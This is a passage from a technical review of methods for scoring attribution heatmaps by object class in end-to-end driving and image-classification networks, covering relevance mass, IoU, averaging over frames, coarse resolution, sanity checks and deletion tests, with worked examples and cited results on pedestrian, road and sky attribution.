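The same heatmap can score high on mass and low on rank. Schaaf and colleagues added a ball to every cat picture in a set of cats and dogs, trained classifiers on these pictures, and scored the cat, the dog and the ball separately. The cat got 0.7 to 0.9 of the mass in networks trained without the balls, but 0.2 to 0.5 in networks trained with them, while the ball's share rose from roughly 0.05–0.1 to as much as 0.8. Grad-CAM often gave the highest mass scores of the four methods tested but consistently did worse on rank, which suggests that most of its attribution lay inside the boxes while its peaks lay outside. The cat's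 rank score fell only slightly, and Schaaf and colleagues suspect that its box was so large that high values landed inside by chance. Relative attribution corrects for this by dividing by area.

The pointing game uses even less of the heatmap. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced it for image classifiers. The analyst names a class that is present in the picture and finds the single highest-scoring point in the heatmap for that class. A hit means that the point lies on an object of the class. The accuracy for each class is

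$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}},$$

and the overall result is the mean over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

A method can score well on position alone. Always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5% on the PASCAL VOC photographs. It scored 42.6% on a harder subset, where the class covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. *There and Back Again* (2020) reports results on the same kind of subset for this reason.

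A steering network has no output for "pedestrian", so the pointing game does not carry over directly. An analyst could record which class the heatmap's highest point falls on in each frame. But a peak that always sat where the road meets the horizon would keep landing on the road or the car ahead, so it makes sense to also score a fixed heatmap, such as the average over all frames. The same check would show how much of a relative attribution of 2.0 comes from where pedestrians usually stand in the image.

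Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, scored an end-to-end driving model in the CARLA simulator by overlap. They turned each heatmap into a set $S$ of highlighted pixels, compared it with the ground-truth set $G$, and calculated

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G \cup S|}, \qquad \text{GTC} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{SC} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|S|}.$$

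These stand for intersection over union, ground-truth coverage and saliency coverage. If $S$ and $G$ have the same number of pixels, both coverage scores equal rank accuracy.

IoU is a poor choice for comparing classes of different sizes. Suppose the highlighted area covers 30% of the image and lane markings cover 1%. Even if every marking is inside the highlighted area, the IoU cannot exceed 1/30, or about 0.03. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn's model scored 0.01 to 0.02 on lane markings and 0.30 to 0.41 on road, and the difference in area could explain much of that gap. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn also point out that their heatmaps often cover only part of a bounding box, which lowers the score even when the model has found the right object. Arras and colleagues object to IoU for a similar reason, which is that a network may need only part of an object to make its decision.

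### Averaging over frames

A study needs one number per class for a whole set of frames, and there is more than one way to calculate it. Suppose that one frame contains a distant pedestrian and another a nearby one:

| Frame | Pedestrian pixel share | Pedestrian attribution share | Relative attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant pedestrian | 0.1% | 1% | 10 |
| Nearby pedestrian | 2% | 2% | 1 |

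The mean of the two ratios is 5.5. The ratio of the totals is (1 + 2) / (0.1 + 2), or 1.4. The mean of ratios weights each frame equally, so frames with tiny pedestrians can dominate it. Nearby pedestrians dominate the ratio of totals because they supply nearly all the pixels. Researchers who report only one of these figures should at least say which. Separate results for near and distant pedestrians would be more useful than either figure.

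Adding two frames without pedestrians halves the mean attribution share, from 1.5% to 0.75%, although nothing has changed in the frames with a pedestrian. The ratio of totals stays at 1.4 because the mean pixel share halves too. The per-frame ratio in the new frames is zero divided by zero. If the software replaces it with zero, the mean of ratios falls from 5.5 to 2.75. In the InfraParis images, where people appear in about half the frames and buses in about 9%, this mistake would halve the score for people and cut the score for buses more than tenfold.

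An analyst who wants to know how much the network uses pedestrians when they are present should average only over frames that contain them. An average over all frames measures how much of the network's total attribution goes to pedestrians in ordinary driving, which depends on both the network's behaviour and the make-up of the test set.

Adding up raw scores across frames before dividing can also mislead. Suppose a frame of straight road has pedestrians on 1% of its pixels, with 2% of the attribution. A second frame shows a sharp bend without pedestrians, and its heatmap has nine times the total score. If the analyst converts each frame's scores to shares first, the relative attribution of pedestrians over the two frames is 2.0. If the analyst adds up the raw scores, pedestrians get 0.2% of the attribution and 0.5% of the pixels, so their relative attribution is 0.4, which suggests that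 the model neglects them.

Such differences in scale are plausible in a steering network. Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, meaning the scores sum to the change in steering from the baseline, so their absolute values sum to at least the size of that change. If the baseline gives a nearly straight course, the change is larger for sharper bends. Grad-CAM scores have no fixed total, so their scale can vary too.

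Pfau and colleagues discuss the same problem for their skin-lesion classifiers. They argue that analysts can average attribution scores directly if the method satisfies completeness, and otherwise need to normalise them within each image or across the dataset. But when they compared two networks with similar confidence, the scores had different distributions, so they concluded that each network needs its own normalisation.

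Video frames are not independent samples either. BDD100K's tracking data has about 18 labelled boxes per person, so a few long encounters could dominate the pedestrian average. A margin of error should therefore come from resampling whole drives rather than single frames.

### When one cell covers a pedestrian and the road

Enlarging a heatmap does not add detail. On a 224 × 224 pixel image, each cell of a 7 × 7 Grad-CAM map covers 32 × 32 pixels, or 1,024 in total. A pedestrian 12 pixels wide and 30 high fills 360 pixels, about a third of one cell. If the analyst enlarges the map by copying each cell's value, the pedestrian gets 35% of that cell's attribution and the background gets 65%, even if the network responded only to the pedestrian. Bilinear interpolation spreads the cell's value into its neighbours, so the pedestrian's share falls to about 24%, even if the pedestrian is at the cell's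 centre.

The pedestrian can also receive too much attribution. If the network responded to a lane line next to the pedestrian, the pedestrian still receives 35% of the cell's attribution. A small object's relative attribution is then that of its neighbourhood.

One response is to widen the mask. Schaaf and colleagues enlarged the areas of their smaller objects by 50% because the Grad-CAM maps were fuzzy. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* allowed a margin of 15 pixels around each object in the pointing game, to be fair to a method whose maps were only 7 cells across. For the pedestrian above, that margin would turn a 12 × 30 rectangle into one of up to 42 × 60, seven times the area, and most of the widened mask would cover road or wall. The relative attribution will also be too high unless the pixel share is recomputed from the wider mask.

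PilotNet's last layer has a single row, so its enlarged heatmap has the same value all the way down each column. Within a column, sky and road therefore receive attribution in proportion to their areas. If the sky's share and the road's share were each constant from column to column, both classes would have a relative attribution of exactly 1, whatever the network had learned.

Earlier layers have smaller cells. The sizes below assume that the analyst stretches each map over the full 66 × 200 input. The last column uses the pedestrian from the previous section, who was 40 metres away and measured about 2 × 6 pixels at this scale.

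| PilotNet layer | Cells | Pixels per cell | Part of a cell that the pedestrian fills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 2 | 14 × 47 | 20 | 60% |
| Convolution 3 | 5 × 22 | 120 | 10% |
| Convolution 5 | 1 × 18 | 733 | 1.6% |

Early layers give a finer grid, but Vinogradova and colleagues found that heatmaps from the first layers of their perception model mostly traced edges. The smallest feature maps, in the middle of the network, were more informative. A pedestrian has a lot of outline for its area and a clear sky has almost none, so an edge-like heatmap would give pedestrians a high relative attribution and sky a low one regardless of what the steering output depends on. Scoring the output of an ordinary edge detector in the same way would show how much of the result comes from edges.

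Studies of image classifiers disagree on how much worse maps become in shallower layers. Selvaraju and colleagues saw a loss, but *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* compared layers with 56, 14 and 7 cells in the shortest dimension and found little difference in pointing accuracy between the first two. At 7 cells, the paper's own method lost only a little accuracy, but maps made from gradients alone became meaningless. A steering network might behave differently, since its shallow layers only have to support one number rather than dozens of classes. It is probably safest to choose the layer on a separate set of frames, as that study did, and also report the scores for neighbouring layers.

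A sharper attribution formula can help without a change of layer. HiResCAM skips Grad-CAM's step of averaging the gradients. In *Seg-XRes-CAM*, Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau treat the two methods as ends of a scale, with an adjustable window for pooling the gradients. In *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation*, Rheude, Wirtz and colleagues (2024) compared versions based on the two methods, using a perception model and a Cityscapes image. For the class "car", the Grad-CAM version also highlighted sky, trees and parts of the street, while the HiResCAM version highlighted only areas related to cars. This is only one image, but it shows that the choice of formula alone can cause sky to receive attribution. On PilotNet's last layer, HiResCAM would still produce a heatmap with only one row.

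NVIDIA's VisualBackProp reaches nearly pixel-level detail, but its last multiplication uses the first layer's activations, so it probably favours edges too. Before testing the highlighted regions in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) widened them by 30 pixels to allow for the larger area that deeper layers draw on. That margin, almost half the height of PilotNet's input, worked for separating important regions from background, but it would merge a pedestrian with nearly everything above and below.

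### Where the segmentation map comes from

Human annotators make the most trustworthy segmentation maps of real roads, but they work slowly. Fine labelling took more than an hour and a half per image for Cityscapes, and at that rate 10,000 frames would take over 15,000 hours. An analyst can instead run a steering network on images already labelled for perception models, because scoring a heatmap does not require a recorded steering angle. The camera position and crop should match those in the network's training data as closely as possible.

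Human-made maps can also leave pixels unlabelled, as in the coarse Cityscapes labels and the InfraParis labels. The analyst should remove these pixels from both the attribution total and the pixel total, and state how much attribution fell on them. Bounding boxes are quicker to draw than outlines, but a box around a pedestrian includes some of the road or wall behind the pedestrian.

A simulator can produce exact segmentation maps with almost no extra work. Arras and colleagues rendered each scene a second time with the lights off and each object in a different colour to get its outline. The CARLA simulator supplies class labels for driving scenes. Researchers can also add or remove a simulated pedestrian and leave everything else the same. But a network trained on real roads may respond differently to rendered ones, so the scores may not apply to real roads.

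For real recordings, the option that takes the least work is to use a perception model to predict the segmentation map. Pfau and colleagues did this for their ink marks, with a network trained on 300 masks produced by a colour-based rule. They looked through the results and judged 95% of the masks to be as good as a human's, but they had no human-labelled set to check this against.

For driving, the main danger is that the perception model also learned from imbalanced data and may miss the same small, dark or unusual pedestrians that the driving network handles badly. Rheude and colleagues report an IoU of 0.774 for their Cityscapes model, which is respectable overall but does not separately measure how well the model finds people.

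The worked example shows how such errors would affect the scores. Pedestrians have 0.5% of the pixels and 1% of the attribution, for a relative attribution of 2.0. Suppose the predicted map labels two fifths of the pedestrian pixels as buildings, and these pixels hold 0.6 percentage points of the attribution. The pixels still labeled as pedestrians make up 0.3% of all pixels and hold 0.4% of the attribution, so the pedestrian score drops by about a third, to 1.3. The score for buildings and vegetation rises only from 0.73 to 0.74, so an analyst would not notice the error from the rest of the table.

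Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Decision-Making of Autonomous Driving via Semantic Attribution*, consider it impractical to label whole driving datasets by hand and avoid pixel-by-pixel maps for the frames they explain. They trained an image generator on unlabelled driving scenes to represent each scene as a set of ellipses. They named the ellipses by checking which BDD segmentation labels they overlapped, and added directions such as "left" or "front" by hand. They trace a driving network's decision back to the ellipses to get a score for each named part of the scene. This takes far less labelling, but a distant pedestrian may be too small to get their own ellipse.

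To check how far the predicted maps can be trusted, an analyst could hand-label a few hundred frames that contain pedestrians, including distant ones and some at night, and compute the class scores with both the hand-labelled and the predicted maps. If the pedestrian score differs noticeably between the two, the predicted maps are not good enough for measuring attribution on pedestrians, even if they are accurate on road and sky.

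## When can a class-by-class attribution score be trusted?

A perfect segmentation map can't correct a misleading heatmap. *TuringPAI* (2026) compares two versions of a path-planning driving model. In one scene, the integrated-gradients maps for both highlight the car ahead, a cyclist and a pedestrian near a crossing. One map also highlights a road user that the other barely marks, but *TuringPAI* treats this only as a possible extra cue. That caution is sensible because a bright patch can come from the attribution method itself, belong to a neighbouring region, or lie on pixels that have no effect on the output.

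### Heatmaps from networks that have learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned, using image classifiers that were not built for driving. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new heatmap with the original. In another, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Its accuracy on unseen pictures was no better than guessing. If a heatmap looks the same after either change, it can't explain what the original network learned.

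Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test of whether a method's maps change when the network's weights are random. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's maps by Grad-CAM's, both failed because their maps did not change noticeably. However, on one measure of structural similarity, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two failing methods.

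When Adebayo and colleagues tested integrated gradients and kept the signs, the correlation between old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. With absolute values, the maps stayed similar, and the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the image still shapes the map when the network is random. For example, a bright sky pixel might have a value of 0.9 and a dark coat pixel a value of 0.2, against a black baseline. If a random network's gradients are equally large at both pixels, the sky pixel scores 4.5 times as high as the coat pixel. An analyst who used absolute values to get one number per class could mistake this difference for a bias towards sky.

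Convolution also makes outlines show up in the heatmap, even when the kernel is random. Adebayo and colleagues worked out the gradient for a single 3 × 3 kernel followed by a ReLU and a sum. Each pixel's gradient depends on which of the ReLUs around it are active, and that pattern is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge.

Later studies, also on classifiers, have questioned how much these tests prove. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that Guided Backpropagation failed partly because of the test images. A handwritten digit on an empty background is the only thing to highlight, so a trained network and a random one can produce the same map even if the method is sound. They built tasks with several objects per image, only one of which determined the label, such as an espresso next to an irrelevant baboon. Maps from random networks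 highlighted both objects, while maps from the trained network highlighted only the espresso. Guided Backpropagation showed this difference as well as plain gradients did. Their evidence is limited to example maps, but a street scene is more like these images than like a lone digit.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that a useless method can pass these checks. Random noise scores very well because two unrelated noise maps have little in common. The paper also explains why a good method's maps should not change completely. Randomising from the output down leaves the early layers intact at first, and if those layers do not respond to a smooth lake, no later layer can. A correct heatmap therefore stays dark on the lake before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues also covered parts of each picture with a blurred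 copy and measured the change in output. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients on this test.

Clear sky is smooth, so a low sky score may only reflect how the early layers treat smooth areas. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends the randomisation tests to perception models. For a steering network, the most useful version would compare class scores instead of whole maps. The analyst would calculate each class's relative attribution in the trained network and in several untrained copies with different random weights. If sky scores 0.6 in all of them, that score is not evidence of anything the network learned from its training data.

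### Attribution in the wrong place

Coarse heatmap cells mix a pedestrian's score with the score of the road behind them, as the previous section showed. Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients can move attribution much further. The invented example below has one feature map with two cells, one on the sky and one on a lane line, and the output depends only on the lane line.

| | Sky | Lane line | Sum |
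|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 1 | |
| Gradient of the output | 0 | 1 | |
| Activation × gradient | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Activation × average gradient (Grad-CAM) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Grad-CAM gives the sky two thirds of the attribution, although changing the sky's activation would not change the output at all.

*Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2025) reports this effect in a perception model that labels road scenes from a 25-band camera. In the paper's example image, the Grad-CAM map for "road marks" showed nearly every pixel contributing. Keeping a separate gradient for each position produced a map that made more sense.

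Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues judge methods by conservativeness, which requires the contributions to add up to the score they explain, much like the completeness rule of integrated gradients. In the example above, activation times gradient satisfies this rule and Grad-CAM does not. They show that several related methods also break it, as does removing negative values with a ReLU. They argue that comparisons between the maps of different networks or layers are then questionable. This is a problem for research on class imbalance, where the obvious experiment compares a network trained on the original data with one trained on rebalanced data. Converting the scores to attribution shares puts both maps on the same scale, but the sky in the example would still have two thirds of the total.

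Keeping a separate gradient for each position does not guarantee conservativeness in the segmentation network either. In PilotNet, which is simpler, the products of activation and gradient at the last convolutional layer sum to the steering output with ReLUs between the layers, apart from the bias terms in later layers.

### A bias planted on purpose

Schaaf and colleagues tested attribution methods on image classifiers with known biases that they had introduced themselves. Besides the set of cat pictures with added balls, they made a set of pictures of five kinds of fruit. In the biased version, apples always appeared in front of an apple tree, while the other fruits had varied backgrounds. They fine-tuned two convolutional networks, EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV1, on the biased and unbiased versions of both sets, which gave eight networks.

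Accuracy tests first confirmed the bias without heatmaps. The biased cat-and-dog networks had accuracies of 0.99 and 0.97 on pictures with balls, but 0.74 and 0.80 on pictures without them. The biased fruit networks' accuracy fell from 0.97 and 0.98 to 0.77. Networks trained without the bias lost at most 0.08 in accuracy when tested on the biased pictures.

Schaaf and colleagues then compared Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Score-CAM. Score-CAM weights feature maps by their effect on the class score instead of by gradients. All four methods detected the planted ball. The ball's relevance mass and rank accuracy rose significantly in both networks, while the dog's mass stayed about the same. In EfficientNet, the apples' mass fell by about 50 percentage points and their rank accuracy by about 30.

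The methods differed on the four fruits without a planted bias. In EfficientNet, Grad-CAM's mass scores changed significantly for three of them and its rank scores for all four, but the change in its rank score for apples narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). LRP showed a significant change only for apples. Some of Grad-CAM's extra changes may be real, since the apple trees could have affected how the network recognised other fruits. Each condition also had only one network, so chance differences between training runs may have contributed to the results.

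Next came a deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring parts of an image and measures the effect on the output. Schaaf and colleagues replaced 9 × 9 pixel patches with random values, starting with the highest attribution, and averaged the drop in the prediction over $P = 100$ steps:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{1+P}\sum_{p=0}^{P}\Big(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(p)})\Big),$$

where $x^{(p)}$ is the image after $p$ steps and $f$ is the network's prediction. AOPC stands for area over the perturbation curve, and a high value means that the deleted patches mattered. The last column shows the result of deleting patches in random order.

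| Network | Class | Grad-CAM | LRP | Integrated gradients | Score-CAM | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet, biased | Cat | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| | Dog | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| MobileNet, biased | Cat | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| | Dog | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| EfficientNet, unbiased | Cat | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| | Dog | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
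| MobileNet, unbiased | Cat | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| | Dog | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.17 |

The heatmaps for dog pictures looked valid, with most of the attribution on the dog. But in the biased EfficientNet, deleting those pixels made almost no difference. The network had probably learned to predict "cat" when a ball was present and "dog" otherwise, so it still predicted "dog" once the dog was gone. The MobileNet result is less clear. Schaaf and colleagues describe the biased networks' dog scores as no higher than random, but MobileNet's were slightly higher. In the unbiased networks, "cat" seems to have become the default prediction instead.

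A steering network may have a default, such as driving straight ahead when nothing in the image pushes the output left or right. When an analyst converts the heatmap for such a frame to class shares, the shares still add up to 100%, so some class will get a high score even if no class affected the steering.

Deletion can also miss a class that matters. In the biased fruit networks, the apple scores were only 0.01 to 0.07, compared with 0.13 for random deletion, even though the networks relied on the apple tree. The tree filled the background, but 100 patches cover at most 8,100 pixels, or 16% of a standard 224 × 224 input. Sky and road are similarly large, so removing the whole class at once is better.

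### Moving and masking parts of the road

Bojarski and colleagues tested PilotNet's heatmaps by shifting parts of the image sideways. They defined the salient regions as the pixels whose VisualBackProp score was above a threshold, plus the 30-pixel margin described earlier. They shifted only the salient regions, only the background, or the whole image, and plotted the median change in steering over 200 images. Shifting the salient regions changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image did. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect.

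This is direct evidence that a steering network's heatmaps can mark regions that control its output, but it doesn't validate the score of any single class. The salient regions included lane lines, road edges and cars, which all moved together. The wide margin probably included a lot of ordinary road. A median over 200 images would be about the same whether pedestrians strongly affected the steering in five of them or in none.

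Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, removed highlighted regions one at a time. Their steering network has five convolutional layers based on PilotNet's, followed by an attention layer that weights 200 image positions. They sampled 500 points in proportion to the attention weights, grouped nearby points into blobs, and set each blob's pixels to zero in turn. If zeroing a blob didn't make the steering prediction worse, they discarded it as spurious. They discarded 62% of blobs on recordings from the company Comma.ai and 58% on recordings from a Hyundai research centre.

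Kim and Canny expected some spurious blobs, because an attention layer has to pass on everything that might matter before later layers filter it. For instance, it may highlight bushes where road signs often stand. A class score from the unfiltered map would then overstate how much the network uses vegetation.

The 62% is only a rough error rate, though, because it counts blobs regardless of size or weight. If two lane lines carry the same information, removing either one may have no effect even though the network uses both. The mask itself can also have an effect, since a black shape on the road could look like an obstacle.

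Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, address the problem of redundancy with two measures for end-to-end driving models that plan a path. Let $\hat{y}$ be the path planned from the full set of image regions $V$, and let $\hat{y}(S)$ be the path planned when only the regions in $S$ are visible. Then

$$F_{\text{suf}}(S) = -\lVert \hat{y}(S) - \hat{y} \rVert_2, \qquad F_{\text{nec}}(S) = \lVert \hat{y}(V \setminus S) - \hat{y} \rVert_2 .$$

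The first measure, sufficiency, is close to zero when $S$ alone reproduces the path. The second, necessity, is high when removing $S$ changes the path. Either lane line in the example above could be sufficient without being necessary.

Yang and colleagues also compared three attribution methods on 1,000 nuScenes samples, using deletion scores, where lower is better. For a planner called BridgeAD, RISE, which hides random parts of the images, scored 0.42, compared with 0.15 for EAGLE, which searches for the most informative regions. The choice of method can therefore change the score a great deal for the same network. Part of EAGLE's advantage comes from choosing regions by how well they do on this kind of test. EAGLE is also slow, taking from 11 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes per sample, depending on the planner.

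Although RISE was the weaker method, the concentration of its attribution still predicted collisions in the planned paths better than the number and layout of objects in the scene did. This supports using attribution as a general warning signal, but it does not show that the score for any particular class is right.

### Low attribution and wrongly low attribution

A steering network's heatmap may pass all these checks and still give pedestrians little attribution. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn point out that not every labelled object affects the driving decision, so a low score can be appropriate. As the first section explained, this is especially likely for pedestrians if drivers mostly brake for them, or if the training frames leave out encounters with them. Kim and Canny, for example, excluded frames in which the car was moving slower than 1 metre per second, which would include any in which it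 was waiting for people to cross.

Attribution is wrongly low only if the pedestrian should have changed the output and didn't change it enough. To test this, an analyst needs pairs of images that are identical except for the pedestrian, and has to compare the network's response with that of a competent driver:

$$\Delta_{\text{net}} = \hat{y}_{\text{with}} - \hat{y}_{\text{without}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{driver}} = y_{\text{with}} - y_{\text{without}} .$$

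| Situation | $\Delta_{\text{driver}}$ for steering | Meaning if $\Delta_{\text{net}}$ is near zero |
|---|---|---|
| Driver steers around a person at the edge of the lane | Clearly not zero | The network neglects the person |
| Driver brakes in a straight line | Zero | The steering is correct, but something else has to brake |
| Person walks along the pavement and driver carries on | Zero | The steering is correct |

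Only the first situation can reveal a harmful bias in a steering-only network. Averaging over all frames with pedestrians would hide that bias by mixing in the other two situations.

Suppose a person is standing at the right edge of the lane. The driver steers left on a curve with a radius of 250 metres, so $\Delta_{\text{driver}}$ is −0.004 in PilotNet's units. The network's output changes by only −0.0005, an eighth of what is needed. This could be a problem with pedestrians or with small objects in general. To find out which, the analyst replaces the person with an object from a common class that has the same size and position and requires the same manoeuvre, such as the visible corner of a parked car. If the output now changes by −0.0036, the network under-responds to pedestrians in particular. If it changes by −0.0005 again, the object's class is probably not the reason. Even a clear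 difference would not prove that the rarity of pedestrians in the training data caused it, because a person also looks different from a car. Proving that requires retraining the network on altered data.

Such pairs are easiest to make in a simulator, because an expert driver can drive the same route with and without the pedestrian. For real images, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, used an image-editing model to add pedestrians and stop signs and to turn green lights red. They kept the car's past motion and intended route fixed, so only the image could change the planned path. In one example, turning the light red changed the plan from driving on to stopping fully.

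They also looked for features inside the network that responded to each edit, amplified those features directly, and measured the change in braking. The direction matched in 61% of cases across the three kinds of edit, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.17). Gagvani and colleagues warn that imperfect edits could distort such results. One control would be to make the same kind of edit where it shouldn't matter, such as adding a person behind a fence, and measure how much the output changes.

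The image pairs also test the heatmap. If adding a pedestrian clearly changes the steering but the pedestrian gets almost no attribution, the error is in the attribution method, not the network.

For frames where the driver braked, the analyst needs a model that outputs both steering and braking, with a separate attribution map for each. Low steering attribution on a pedestrian is acceptable if the braking attribution is high and removing the pedestrian makes the model brake less. If the pedestrian affects neither output, the model has failed to respond. Kim and Canny's network and PilotNet output only steering, so low attribution on pedestrians in these frames is not evidence that either is biased.

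## What have class-by-class measurements of driving networks found?

Few researchers have measured how much a driving network's output depends on each object class, and their results cover road markings and vehicles far better than pedestrians or sky. Some of the networks only steer, some also brake, and some choose from a short list of driving actions, so a low dependence on pedestrians does not mean the same thing in each.

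### Class profiles of steering networks

Jason Chalom's master's dissertation at the University of the Witwatersrand, *The Application of Attribution Methods to Explain an End-To-End Model*, comes closest to examining which classes a steering network uses. Chalom reproduced NVIDIA's 2016 PilotNet set-up but trained six convolutional architectures instead of one. His scheme, GradSUM, combines Grad-CAM maps with segmentation maps to profile the model for each epoch (one pass through the training data).

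Chalom compared the profiles with the mean squared steering error and with an autonomy metric, which tracks when a human would have to take over to prevent a dangerous situation. The models achieved good losses, but judging by the profiles, only three of the six had learned meaningful information about the scene. He had made two of the architectures simple as controls. They did well on both measures with the training data and poorly with other data, and their overall activation percentages were close to zero. He concludes that they had learned too little, or had over-trained on features that do not help a car drive safely.

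A low loss therefore did not guarantee a meaningful profile. One plausible explanation is that most recorded driving is nearly straight, so a network that always steers straight ahead gets a low loss. Its output hardly responds to the image, so its heatmaps are almost empty. This explanation fits the two simple models less well, because their poor results on new data suggest that they had memorised details of the training images.

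Grad-CAM can also give an almost empty map for a network that uses lane edges, because its averaging step and ReLU can discard steering evidence. For the simple models, the results on new data support Chalom's interpretation without relying on the heatmaps.

The dissertation's abstract does not name the datasets, mention class imbalance or give a figure for any object class, so it offers no evidence on whether pedestrians receive less attribution than road or sky. Profiles from successive epochs could in principle show whether a network starts to use common classes earlier than rare ones.

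Khan and colleagues used a steering network in the CARLA simulator, with the throttle fixed. It has three convolutional layers and, based on the listed layer sizes, about 9,000 weights, compared with PilotNet's 250,000. The Grad-CAM heatmaps come from the third convolutional layer, where each cell of the 25 × 25 grid corresponds to about 5 × 5 pixels of the image. In six rows of sample images, the heatmaps marked fences, road lines (in two rows), vehicles, the boundary between sidewalk and road, and the road itself. In one row, the network seemed to respond only to the visible road lines and not to shadows. The evidence is qualitative because these are sample images without totals by class.

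Other published examples largely agree. In *Multi-task Learning with Attention for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Grad-CAM maps for randomly picked CARLA images highlighted the centre line and the border between road and sidewalk. The maps for the paper's own model also highlighted the vehicle ahead, while those for CILRS, an older model in the comparison, sometimes highlighted irrelevant points. Bojarski and colleagues found that PilotNet responds to lane markings, road edges and other cars, and also to bushes lining the road. Class totals cannot distinguish vegetation that marks the road edge, which can affect steering, from a treetop, which probably does not, because a segmentation map gives both the same label.

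### Removing and merging classes

Khan and colleagues also trained a steering network on segmentation maps instead of camera images. Its input had 13 channels, one for each CARLA class. After training, they set one channel at a time to zero and measured how much the mean squared steering error increased. Removing sidewalks or road lines increased the error dramatically, and removing roads or fences had the next largest effect. Road lines are thin, so this result suggests that a class does not need a large share of the pixels to affect steering.

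The test shows which labels carry information about steering, but a network that works from camera images may use other cues. Setting a channel to zero also leaves pixels that belong to no class, a case absent from the network's training data. Khan and colleagues suggest relabelling the road lines as road instead, so that they blend into their surroundings.

Averaging the error over all frames also makes rare classes look unimportant, even though removing them can cause serious errors in the few frames where they matter. Suppose that pedestrians affect the correct steering in 1% of frames, and that removing them adds 0.04 to the squared error in those frames. That corresponds to an error of 0.2 on CARLA's steering scale of −1 to 1, or 14 degrees for the car in this study. The average squared error over all frames would rise by only 0.0004. A class with the same effect in every frame would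 raise it by 0.04, a hundred times as much.

Khan and colleagues used the Grad-CAM maps and the removal test to reduce the 13 labels to 7. They moved pedestrians, vegetation, walls and buildings into "other", and poles and traffic signs into "fences". They then trained one perception model on each set of labels and passed each model's compressed description of the scene to a separate steering module. The table gives the steering module's mean squared error in thousandths.

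| Labels | Training error | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 5.68 | 9.59 | 9.15 |
| Merged | 4.64 | 9.20 | 9.11 |

With either set, the test error of 9.1 thousandths corresponds to a typical steering error of about 6.7 degrees, so steering on these routes did not require a separate label for pedestrians. This is little evidence about whether pedestrians matter for driving, since a car with a fixed throttle cannot brake for them. The experiment also gives no result for sky, because CARLA's list had no sky label. Those pixels probably counted as "none".

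### How training and object size change a class's score

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn studied models that steer, accelerate and brake in CARLA. Their baseline, TCP, processes the front camera image with ResNet-34, a 34-layer convolutional network, and combines the result with the car's speed and route. Their version, DTCP, adds a diversity loss, which rewards the network during training when its feature maps respond to different parts of the image. The table shows the overlap (IoU) between each model's highlighted area and three classes.

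| Town | Road, TCP | Road, DTCP | Sidewalk, TCP | Sidewalk, DTCP | Road line, TCP | Road line, DTCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town01 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Town02 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Town03 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Town05 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The road's score increased about twentyfold when Mirzaie and Rosenhahn changed the training loss. Road is equally common in the simulator for both models, so its frequency can't explain the increase. Anyone who attributes a class's score to its frequency in the training data first has to rule out effects like this.

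The size of the highlighted area may account for part of the increase. If road covers 40% of the image and a heatmap highlights half of the image at random, the two areas share 20% of the image and together cover 70%. This gives an IoU of 0.29, nearly DTCP's score in Town01. A very small highlighted area would score close to zero even if all of it lay on the road. Saliency coverage, the fraction of the highlighted area that lies on the class, would help distinguish these cases, but the road comparison includes only IoU.

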